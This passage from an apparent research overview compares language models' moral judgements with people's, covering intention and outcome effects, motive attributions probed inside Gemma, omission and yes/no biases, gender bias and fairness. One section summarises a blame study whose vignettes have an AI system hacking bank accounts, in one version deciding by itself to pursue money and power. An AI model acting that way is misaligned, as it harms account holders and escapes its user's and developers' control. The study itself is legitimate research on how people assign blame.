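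*Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Research's overview of the field, describes a real case resembling the imaginary Model A in tests based on the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. On one measure of how much a single feature shifts the choice, GPT-4 scored above 0.9, while people scored about 0.6.

Sauter and Schirmer found that a model can often disagree with people about a dilemma and still change its answers in similar ways when the dilemma changes. They surveyed 132 people on 20 of their dilemmas and sorted each answer to the original version as for breaking the rule, against it, or undecided. GPT-4o mini fell in the same category as people on 65% of the dilemmas. The small open-weight model OpenHermes 2.5 did so on 35%, about what guessing among three categories would give. But when the researchers added benefits or emotional detail, the changes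 in OpenHermes's answers followed the changes in people's answers slightly more closely. Its rank correlations were 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Twenty dilemmas are too few to show that OpenHermes is better at this, but its poor agreement on the original dilemmas did not indicate that it would do so well.

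## Do models weigh intention and outcome as people do?

When the facts of a story changed, language models from 2023 usually shifted their moral judgements in the same direction as people, but often by much more. There is less evidence on current models. Most of it concerns the motives that models attribute to a person, and models tend to attribute kinder motives than people do.

### The models of 2023

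Almeida and colleagues repeated their eight experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and in most of them collected 100 replies from each model. One experiment used Knobe's story about a chairman whose programme either harms or helps the environment. For each reply, the model was given only one version of the story. It rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and then answered yes or no to whether he had acted intentionally.

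On the second question, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional and the help unintentional in every reply, whereas 82% of Knobe's participants called the harm intentional and 23% called the help intentional. Llama 2 leaned the same way but less consistently. A recent replication with people found a sharper split than Knobe did, with about 90% calling the harm intentional and under 8% the help, so the models' averages may not be far from those of some groups of people. The three models' unanimity is stranger, because if 50 people each had a 90% chance of saying yes, about five would say no.

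A model's repeated blame ratings also varied less than the ratings of different people. For the harm version, the standard deviation averaged 0.30 across the four models, compared with 1.32 for people. Claude 2.1 rated the helpful chairman at 3 every time. The other three models gave more blame for the harm and more praise for the help than people did. Lower variation was common in the eight experiments, but when the question was whether someone had broken a rule, the models' answers varied almost as much as people's.

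Almeida and colleagues also repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on outcome effects. In one of them, each participant read a single ending. Before learning it, participants estimated how likely a bad result was. Afterwards they answered six questions, about the probability of harm, whether the person had good reason to expect none, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. The researchers measured the effect of the ending on each answer with Cohen's d:

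d = (average after the bad ending − average after the harmless ending) / standard deviation

The largest of the six effects among people was 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro showed clear effects only on the two questions about probability and expectation, but these were also large, at 3.00 and 2.70.

The models' answers varied less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.88 compared with 1.62. This explains part of the difference in effect size, because d is the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation. If a model's averages had moved as far apart as people's did, the smaller spread alone would have raised d from 0.83 to about 1.5. That could account for the models' smallest effects, but a d of 5.97 would need a spread only a seventh as wide as people's. The ending probably also moved the models'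 average judgements further than people's.

In the other experiment, participants read both endings before answering. Among people, this left only small effects on everything except blame and punishment. The four models went in different directions:

| Model | Valid replies, one ending | Valid replies, both endings | Correlation with people, both endings | Effect of the outcome when both endings were shown |
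|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99 | 99 | 0.96 | Remained only for blame and punishment |
| Claude 2.1 | 77 | 86 | 0.86 | Shrank for recklessness and negligence, grew for blame and punishment |
| Llama 2 | 54 | 90 | 0.82 | Grew for five of the six questions |
| Gemini Pro | 28 | 27 | 0.95 | None detected |

GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern. It put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 valid replies, yet still assigned more blame after the bad one. In Claude 2.1, the effect on negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73 while the effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. The correlations alone don't reveal these differences, since even Llama 2 scored 0.82. They may also be inflated, because the averages seem to mix probabilities out of 100 with ratings out of 7, and anyone who uses both scales normally will give higher numbers on the first.

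The many unusable replies are a more serious problem. Models returned too few numbers, too many or none at all, and Gemini Pro's results rest on fewer than 30 replies in each experiment. Such results can be fragile. For example, Llama 2's estimates of the risk differed between the two groups of replies before it had received either ending. The text was identical for both groups at that point, so the difference must have come from chance or from which replies the researchers had to discard.

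### What researchers have tested since

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested current models on all four combinations of intention and outcome, or to have varied only luck and asked them to assign blame. So nobody yet knows whether the latest models judge a failed attempt more harshly than an accident, as Cushman's participants did, or whether a bad outcome still affects their judgements as strongly as it affected GPT-4's in 2023.

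Several recent studies come close to testing this. The largest, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), asked 32 models how much responsibility and blame people deserved in stories that ended badly. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but picks that building anyway. A soldier who also knows carries out the order, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates the blame each of the three deserves as none, low, medium or high.

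The best model, Grok 4.3, gave the same rating as the human judges 58% of the time, averaged over both kinds of question and four styles of instruction. Its ranking of the people in each story had a correlation of 0.63 with the judges' ranking. Larger open-weight models generally agreed with the judges more than smaller ones did.

Two psychology experts answered the questions, and the researchers kept only the 7,639 on which they agreed. That makes it harder to blame the models' mistakes on ambiguous stories, though two experts are a poor guide to how the public would answer.

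The study can't show how models weigh intention against outcome, because every story has a bad outcome. Yu and colleagues also define intention as acting deliberately, whether or not the person meant to cause the harm. The soldier fires the gun deliberately, so he counts as acting with intention even if he would much rather have spared the workers. The study's "foreknowledge" is closer to the belief that Cushman varied, although it includes what a person should have foreseen as well as what they did.

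*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models condemned acts more in stories they also rated as more harmful, but the stories did not vary harm and intention separately. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) holds the quality of a decision fixed and varies only chance. However, it measures which of two tools a model chooses after reading a note about an earlier run, not how much the model blames anyone.

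In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran twelve classic experiments, including the one about the chairman, on ten newer models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. They tried four ways of instructing each model, from giving it no identity to giving it a detailed life story. They scored how closely the sizes of the effects matched those in people, with 1 for a perfect match. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.27. They estimate that a faithful repetition with new human participants would score about 0.93, falling short of 1 only because of chance.

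The models' main failing was that they often showed large effects on different tests from people. On individual tests, a model tended either to reproduce the human result closely or to miss it almost entirely. These scores pool Knobe's study with eleven others, most of which have nothing to do with morality, and many of the models are small and cheap. Even so, the scores are a reason not to assume that newer models simply show stronger versions of the human effects.

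### A whistleblower's motives

Cushman's stories state what Jenny wants and expects, but observers of a real dispute usually have to infer a person's wants and expectations from their actions. A model could give stated intentions the same weight as people do and still reach different verdicts on real disputes if it infers different intentions.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared such inferences using a story about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the fraud within the clinic, to the authorities or to a newspaper. Brotzeller and colleagues had collected the human answers from two samples. A group of 125 people read about the events as something that had just happened in their own team, and a group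 of 742 read about them as something they had heard of later.

Wu and Dreher gave the story to five models. Each model answered as 200 simulated people for each of the physician's four choices, in both versions of the story. The simulated people's ages, genders and student status were drawn to match the human samples. They rated the physician's character and four possible motives on a six-point scale. The motives were duty, wanting to help others, self-interest, and hostility, meaning a wish to harm or humiliate someone or make them look bad.

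The models largely agreed with people about the physician's character. Across the four choices, their average character ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller human sample. But a correlation over four averages is weak evidence. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated a physician who kept quiet and one who went to the newspaper almost identically.

The results for motives differ. The table shows how much each average rating changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, in the version where the events had just happened.

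| | People | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

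People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud than of one who kept quiet, but they also rated the one who reported it as more hostile towards the colleague. Three of the five models rated that physician as slightly less hostile. People rated the wish to help others as no stronger in the physician who reported the fraud, perhaps because keeping quiet helps the colleague, whereas all five models rated it as stronger. Averaged across all conditions, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and hostility 1.07 points lower.

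People who saw more hostility in the physician tended to rate the physician's character lower, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This is weak evidence that models give bad motives less weight, because the models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale, leaving little variation in which a link could show up. Each simulated person also rated motives and character in the same reply, so the link doesn't show that one judgement led to the other.

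The models' ratings also varied less than people's with how the story was told. The people who had heard about the events later attributed 0.34 points less duty to the physician than the other group did. The models' ratings differed by at most 0.07 points between the two tellings. The human groups were recruited separately and differed in age, so the telling may not explain the difference between them.

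### Is the malice missing or held back?

A model might give a low rating for hostility because it doesn't infer hostility, or because it infers hostility but gives a kinder answer. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to distinguish these explanations by inspecting the internal activity of Gemma 4 12B, a small model. They registered their main predictions in advance.

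When the physician reported the fraud, Gemma rated the physician's motives more charitably than people did, as the earlier five models had. Wu and Shi found the same slant in four much stronger models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which they tested in October 2026. Across the three ways of reporting, the Claude models rated the wish to help 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and hostility 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. Their ratings of duty were close to people's except when the physician went to the newspaper.

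A model processing a text stores information as long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from those numbers. Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events. Each event had four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's reason for acting. The probes could then estimate how strongly a motive was present in Gemma's internal activity just before it rated the physician.

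Wu and Shi put the probe's reading and Gemma's rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 the level for texts that state an opposing motive. They took both measurements at the same point in the same prompt.

| Motive | Reported within the clinic: probe | Rating | Reported to the authorities: probe | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
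| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings and the probe's readings did not differ reliably for self-interest and hostility, so there was no sign that Gemma inferred malice without reporting it. For duty and helping others, the ratings were well above the probe's readings. Gemma even rated the physician's sense of duty higher than it rated duty in texts that stated it outright.

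A low probe reading is good evidence that a motive is absent only if the probe can detect that motive when it is present. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that the physician wanted to harm the colleague, the hostility reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave the physician a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and Gemma's rating by 0.20. For self-interest, a sentence about the two doctors competing for a position raised the rating by 0.50 but the reading by only 0.03, so the probe apparently missed an inference that affected the answer. The evidence that Gemma made no inference about motive beyond what its answers showed is therefore stronger for hostility than for self-interest.

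Even for hostility, the probe looks for one particular pattern in the model's activity. The information could be there in some other form.

Gemma's free-text answers also mentioned malice less often than people's did. Brotzeller and colleagues asked 201 people to explain why an insurance employee, Stephan, had reported his colleagues or kept quiet. Depending on what he did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each choice, and at most 1% of its completions mentioned such a wish. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, the share rose to between 55% and 93%. With a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair instead, it was 7% or less. Gemma could evidently attribute malice, but it seldom did so unless the story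 gave Stephan a reason for it.

Wu and Shi then intervened on Gemma's internal activity, a technique called steering. They took the average activity for texts that state a motive, subtracted the average for texts that state the opposing one, and added a multiple of the difference at the point where Gemma gives its rating:

new activity = old activity + α × (average for the motive − average for its opposite)

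Before the intervention, Gemma's hostility ratings averaged 0.70 points below people's. The intervention closed this gap at α = 0.88. Random changes of the same size had ruined Gemma's output in an earlier test, so the direction of the change mattered. But the intervention also brought self-interest almost up to the human level and raised the wish to help, which was already too high. If the added activity had represented only hostility, the wish to help should have stayed the same or fallen.

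Gemma's ratings of duty were harder to correct. Pushing the model towards the opposite of duty barely changed them until α reached 0.8, and then they dropped steeply. They matched people's ratings at an α of about 0.9, but by then Gemma's ratings of the wish to help had fallen 0.81 points below the human average. Wu and Shi found no single change that made the ratings of all four motives match people's.

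### Why the models' answers differ from people's

One explanation is that models pick up an ordinary human tendency from text and then exaggerate it. Suppose a model learns the proportions that Knobe found, 82% and 23%, and later training pushes it towards whichever answer is more likely. If that training squared the odds, the proportions would become 95% and 8%. If it raised the odds to the fourth power, they would become 99.8% and 0.8%, and a few dozen replies would often be unanimous. Lowering the temperature would have the same effect, but Almeida and colleagues used fairly high temperatures (0.85 to 1.2), so most of the sharpening would have to come from training.

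Some independent evidence suggests that models learn everyday habits of judgement. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated an experiment on what makes people call someone negligent. Under an economic theory of law, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. The models' judgements depended much more on whether the precaution was normal than on whether it was worth the cost, which is the opposite of what reciting the legal rule should produce.

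The idea that models exaggerate the effects found in people fits the chairman study and the hindsight study with one ending. It fits the whistleblower studies badly. Reporting the fraud didn't change people's ratings of the wish to help, so there was no effect to exaggerate, yet all five models gave higher ratings. Exaggeration also can't explain why most of Llama 2's outcome effects grew when it was given both endings, since people's effects shrink when they are given both.

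Safety training is a more natural explanation for the whistleblower results. Developers train chat models to be polite and to avoid unfounded accusations, which might teach them to assume the best of people. Models also judge people favourably in studies that don't involve whistleblowers. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested how being the victim of a wrong affects ratings of someone's moral character, and found that recent models rated both victims and non-victims higher than people did. In Hosseini and colleagues' kidney stories, both people and models held patients less responsible if they had given up the harmful habit after the diagnosis. When judging responsibility for being denied the kidney, some models lowered their ratings considerably more than people did.

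But the models aren't always more lenient than people. Gemma rated a physician who kept quiet as less dutiful and less helpful than people did, and three of the 2023 models blamed the chairman more than people did. Hosseini and colleagues also found that models and people agreed closely on whether patients were responsible for their harmful behaviour, although the models rated the consequences as less the patients' fault. A general tendency to avoid criticism would have lowered the responsibility ratings too.

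The best way to test the role of training is to compare a model before and after it. Wu and Shi tried this with Gemma, but the version without chat training used too narrow a part of the rating scale for its ratings to be compared. The probe's readings of hostility were no higher in that version than in the finished model, which is weak evidence that the malice was missing before safety training began. The surplus of virtue, which appears in the ratings but not in the probe's readings, looks more like something later training added, but nobody has shown this directly.

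Later training seems to have the opposite effect on models' judgements of the chairman story. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links a stronger side-effect effect to fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. If fine-tuning only made models more charitable, it should have made them less likely to call the chairman's harm intentional.

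Finally, the models may have memorised famous experiments. The chairman story has been in textbooks and papers for two decades, and a model that had memorised only the main finding, that people judge the harm intentional but not the help, would give the unanimous answers that Almeida and colleagues recorded. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the models recognised most of the classic studies. Yet rewording the tasks and removing identifying details changed the agreement score by at most 5.2 percentage points, and recognising a study did not mean that a model could reproduce its results. These results count against memorisation as a general explanation, although they don't rule it out for the chairman story.

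New stories are a better test, because a model can't have memorised the answers. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that older GPT models shared people's tendency to blame driverless cars more than human drivers, even in a story unlikely to have been in the training data. Memory is an even less likely explanation for the whistleblower results, because a model repeating the published human ratings would have reported the hostility that those participants saw.

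## Does it matter to a model who acted, or whether anyone acted at all?

Language models often recommend doing nothing in dilemmas where people are readier to act, and they tend to respond more harshly to a man's misconduct than to a woman's. To study such effects, researchers vary whether the actor causes a harm or lets it happen, whether the actor is a person or a machine, and what the person's gender or job is. Replacing a person with a machine lowers perceived agency, which is how able the actor seems to plan and choose. Changing the person's gender should not affect perceived agency, unless the model relies on a stereotype of men as the ones who act and women as the ones who suffer.

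### Acting and letting harm happen

People tend to judge causing a harm more harshly than allowing an equal one, and many prefer to do nothing when a choice is hard. Psychologists call this *omission bias*. Fränken and colleagues found no sign of it in their stories about Noor and others, but they asked people to rate what someone else had done. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked people and models what to do.

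The first of the four studies compared 285 Americans with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that thirteen stories were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. Nine were collective action problems, which set a person's own interest against the group's, such as whether to save water in a drought.

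In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. This was true whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so an attachment to rules can't explain the difference.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports odder results for collective action problems. One story concerns a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Overall the models were more altruistic than people, but on these figures only when altruism required no action.

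People share the models' preference for inaction in moral dilemmas, but less strongly. In the collective action problems, only the models showed this preference.

### Inaction, or just "no"?

A model can also appear to favour inaction because it tends to answer "no". In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas for their second study and recruited another 474 people. In a third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average depending on whether the question asked about acting or not acting. The four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

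Models also lean towards "no" on subjects other than morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced a neutral choice between A and B with "yes" and "no" in questions on such subjects. In English, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model.

This makes some tests of omission bias hard to interpret. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. Doing nothing leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so a driver who had decided whether the deer should be killed would intervene in only one of them.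 Lee and colleagues counted how often models did nothing in both versions.

| Model | Did nothing in both versions | Stepped in in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

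In each of the three open-weight families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), the larger model chose to do nothing in both versions less often than the smaller one. But answering "no" meant doing nothing in every question, so a model that leans towards "no" gets the same score as one that leans towards inaction. A second question about the deer, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would have distinguished the two leanings, because answering "yes" to it means doing nothing.

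The percentages also come from unusually difficult cases. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each dilemma as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the dilemmas on which the five firmly disagreed. The average rate of double inaction was about 30% in the dilemmas they kept and 12% in a sample of those they dropped. They collected no human answers. Double inaction is also not always a mistake, since a driver might reasonably refuse to order the deer's death and yet think it wrong to stop a friend from ending its pain.

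Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined the answer format itself in ten newer models, using twenty established dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. He asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it, and he printed either "yes" or "no" first. For each printed order he calculated a gap, which is the probability that the model endorses a course when "yes" stands for it, minus the probability when "no" does. Two averages then separate the pull of the word from the pull of its place on the page:

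word effect = (gap with "yes" first + gap with "no" first) / 2

position effect = (gap with "yes" first − gap with "no" first) / 2

With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when that meant answering "yes" rather than "no" (a gap of −0.91). With "no" first, the gap was about −0.49. This gives a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. Written reasoning removed most of the gap.

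A small gap can mislead. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was only −0.08 when "yes" came first. Huang then replaced the words with the letters A and B, and balanced which letter came first and which verdict each stood for, so that neither wording nor position could favour one side. Without written reasoning, Luna favoured the approving verdict by 0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned the same way, but less. Current models' format biases therefore differ in kind and direction, so applying a single correction for a bias towards "no" would make some of those biases worse.

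Huang also let models state a decision in their own words and had a second model classify it. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions mostly matched the models' ratings on numerical scales. Researchers can avoid most of the trouble this way. But Huang varied only the questions, not the stories, so his results do not show whether current models still prefer inaction.

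### What chat training adds

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly. The version without any fine-tuning showed neither, nor did Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The researchers concluded that the biases probably come from training models to behave as companies and users think a good chatbot should. Because Centaur was also fine-tuned, its results suggest that fine-tuning produces the biases only when it is for chat.

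The comparison covers one family of models, and it has a weakness that an equation of Huang's makes clear. He describes the probability that a model endorses a course of action as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

where θ is the model's own leaning, as measured by its ratings, and m is the pull of the wording, which is added in one form of the question and subtracted in the other. The last term, s, is small if the model's answers switch abruptly as its leaning changes and large if they change gradually. Suppose a model is undecided (θ = 0) and m is 0.2. With s = 0.1, the two wordings give probabilities of 88% and 12%. With s = 1, they give 55% and 45%. A model that hedges can thus have the same susceptibility to wording as a decisive one and show far less of it. If the version of Llama without fine-tuning gave less decisive answers, some of the difference that Cheung and colleagues attribute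 to chat training may be a difference in decisiveness.

### When a machine is the actor

People see very little mind in most machines but still hold some of them responsible. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 26 AI systems, animals, people and objects on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, was the highest-rated AI on planning and self-control, scoring about the same as a chicken.

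The researchers measured *moral agency* with two further questions: how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad result. A self-driving Tesla scored highest among the AI systems, level with a chimpanzee but below a corporation and an adult human. Cicero scored fairly low even though it seems to be the best planner among the machines, probably because a board-game program, unlike a car, can't kill anyone.

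Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decides for itself. In their story, an AI makes money by hacking bank accounts. In one version the user orders the hacking, in another the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack, and in a third the AI decides by itself to pursue money and power. Between 50 and 60 people read each version and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

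| Who decided | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants put more blame on whichever party chose to hack. Letting the AI also choose the goal made almost no difference. The user still got a blame rating of 49 when they had chosen neither the goal nor the method. In other experiments, adding the AI's developer to the story made people see the user as less of a cause, but didn't reduce how much they saw the AI as one.

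Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. Participants now consistently rated the person as more of a cause than the AI, even where the two had performed the same action in their respective stories.

Other experiments on people have produced mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones and another in which they blamed the automated driver less when both had made a mistake. Carro and Lagnado cite a study in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same farming decision. In another, people blamed robots more than humans for failing to choose the option with the best overall consequences. If that last result holds generally, people expect machines to act in some dilemmas where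 they would excuse a person for not acting, and a model's preference for inaction would match what people expect of humans better than what they expect of machines.

People also apply different fairness norms to machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about economic games in which either a person or a language model acting for that person made the decisions. Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible decision was. They could earn extra money by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of.

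In the dictator game, participants rated the splits as less appropriate when a model made them, although the most common answers stayed the same. In the ultimatum game, they thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than one from a person. They did not object more when a model rejected an offer than when a person did.

Blount's responders were more lenient when a random device made the offer, but a random device doesn't favour either side. A language model that divides money on someone's behalf acts for a client who gains from a low offer. Replacing a person with a machine therefore removes the selfish intention only if the machine isn't acting for someone who benefits.

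There is little evidence on how language models judge machines. Apart from Chu and colleagues' work on driverless cars, no published study appears to have asked models to judge the same act when a person does it and when a machine does it.

The hacking stories would make a good test, because the swap separates the actor from the role. Let R be the extra blame for doing the hacking instead of giving the instruction, and H the extra blame for being human. If the two simply add up, then:

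- when the AI hacks, its blame minus the person's is R − H
- when the person hacks, the person's blame minus the AI's is R + H

In the version where the AI chose to hack, people's ratings give R − H = 73.7 − 49.7 = 24. If a model's ratings gave the same gap of 24 there and a gap of 50 in the swapped story, R would be 37 and H would be 13. A researcher could compare these values with people's even if the model's ratings were harsher throughout.

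A chat model judging an AI is judging something like itself, and its developer may have trained it to describe AI systems in a particular way. The researcher could therefore call the machine "a robot", "a computer program" or "an AI system" in different versions, and ask Ladak and colleagues' questions about each in separate conversations. If blame rises and falls with the model's ratings of agency, perceived agency plausibly explains the difference. If blame changes with the label but the ratings don't, the model has probably learned to treat the words differently.

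### Gender, pronouns and status

To test whether a person's social group affects a model's verdict, researchers usually change a few words that identify the person. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) uses 550 sentences from ETHICS, a collection of labelled moral judgements. A typical sentence says that someone deserves a raise because they bring in lots of clients. The researchers wrote 26 variants of each sentence, changing "I" to "you", "she", "they" or a name, or adding a phrase such as "as a man". Nine models then classified all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair.

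The models rated sentences fair more often when they were about non-binary people, and less often when they were about men or addressed to "you". Grok 4, the most accurate model, was 19.6% more likely to rate a sentence fair when its subject was one non-binary person, described in the third person. It was 22.9% more likely to rate a sentence unfair when it addressed a group of men as "you".

Some of this may come from the wording. Unlike "I deserve a raise", "I, as a man, deserve a raise" can sound as if being a man were part of the reason. The models were also fairly poor at the task, with average accuracy ranging from 53% to 76%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, since half of the sentences were fair.

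Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested longer and more natural requests for advice. Their GAMA-Bench contains 1,298 conflicts in which the narrator has behaved badly, each told once by a man and once by a woman. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Ten models wrote free-form replies, which Gemini 3 Pro scored for features such as harsh wording, empathy and putting all the blame on the narrator.

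In conflicts between couples, all ten models fully blamed male narrators more often than female narrators, by an average of 23 percentage points. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which fully blamed 76.7% of the men and 39.3% of the women. In public conflicts, such as disputes at work, the average gap was about 6 points.

The gap between 23 and 6 points may partly reflect a difference in how the two sets of stories are designed. When the narrator of a couple's conflict changes from a woman to a man, the partner also changes from a boyfriend to a girlfriend. The models may therefore be reacting to a female victim as well as to a male wrongdoer, or assuming that a man's coercion is more dangerous. In the public conflicts only the narrator's gender changes, so the 6 points are a cleaner estimate of the effect of the actor's gender, although the models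 may also be less biased in public disputes.

The scoring could also add to the difference. Gemini 3 Pro scored replies that often revealed the narrator's gender, and it was also one of the ten models, with a gap of 22 points in its own replies about couples.

Neither study included human judgements of the same texts, so it is unclear whether these gender effects are specific to models or learned from people. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials of dilemmas involving protected attributes on nine models, and found that the groups favoured varied with the model and the dilemma.

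*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested the effect of social status by asking models to sentence either a doctor or a receptionist for stealing from patients. In an earlier human study, people gave higher-status offenders about eight months more. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist, while the sentences from two ChatGPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by three months or less in either direction. Most of these models seem to give less weight to an offender's job than people do, but the comparison is rough because there were only ten replies per version and the human study used a different story.

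### Credit for being a victim

People also tend to think better of someone's character after that person has been wronged, even though the wrong was someone else's act. The same study tested models for this effect with a story in which a student, Lucia, lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. In the benchmark human study, being a victim raised ratings of moral character by about 0.5 points on a nine-point scale. The increase was also 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, but it was larger for the other four models, reaching 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

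A second set of stories was about sexual assault. People gave a victim 1.1 points more than a non-victim, but only 0.2 points more if she had first consented to intimacy and then wanted to stop. The study reports no such drop in models' ratings. But only the two ChatGPT models gave enough usable answers to compare the two victims, and both rated each victim 9 out of 9. One of them also gave 9 to the woman who had not been assaulted. Because every victim was rated at the top of the scale, a difference like the one in people would have been hard to detect.

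## Do models judge divisions and punish unfairness as people do?

Language models mostly agree with people about which divisions are unfair. But many models object to small inequalities that people accept, and some punish a slightly unequal split even when punishment is expensive. Models also answer more uniformly than people when two patients need the same scarce treatment. Researchers have varied how unequal a division is, what punishment costs and what the recipients are like, but they don't appear to have varied the intention behind a division while keeping the division the same. Economists used that method to show that people care about more than the amounts.

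### A formula for disliking inequality

Economists often describe how people play the ultimatum game with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It gives the value U that a player places on a division:

U = own share − α × (other's share − own share), if the player gets less

U = own share − β × (own share − other's share), if the player gets the same or more

Alpha (α) measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other person, and beta (β) measures how much the player dislikes having more. If both are zero, the player cares only about their own money.

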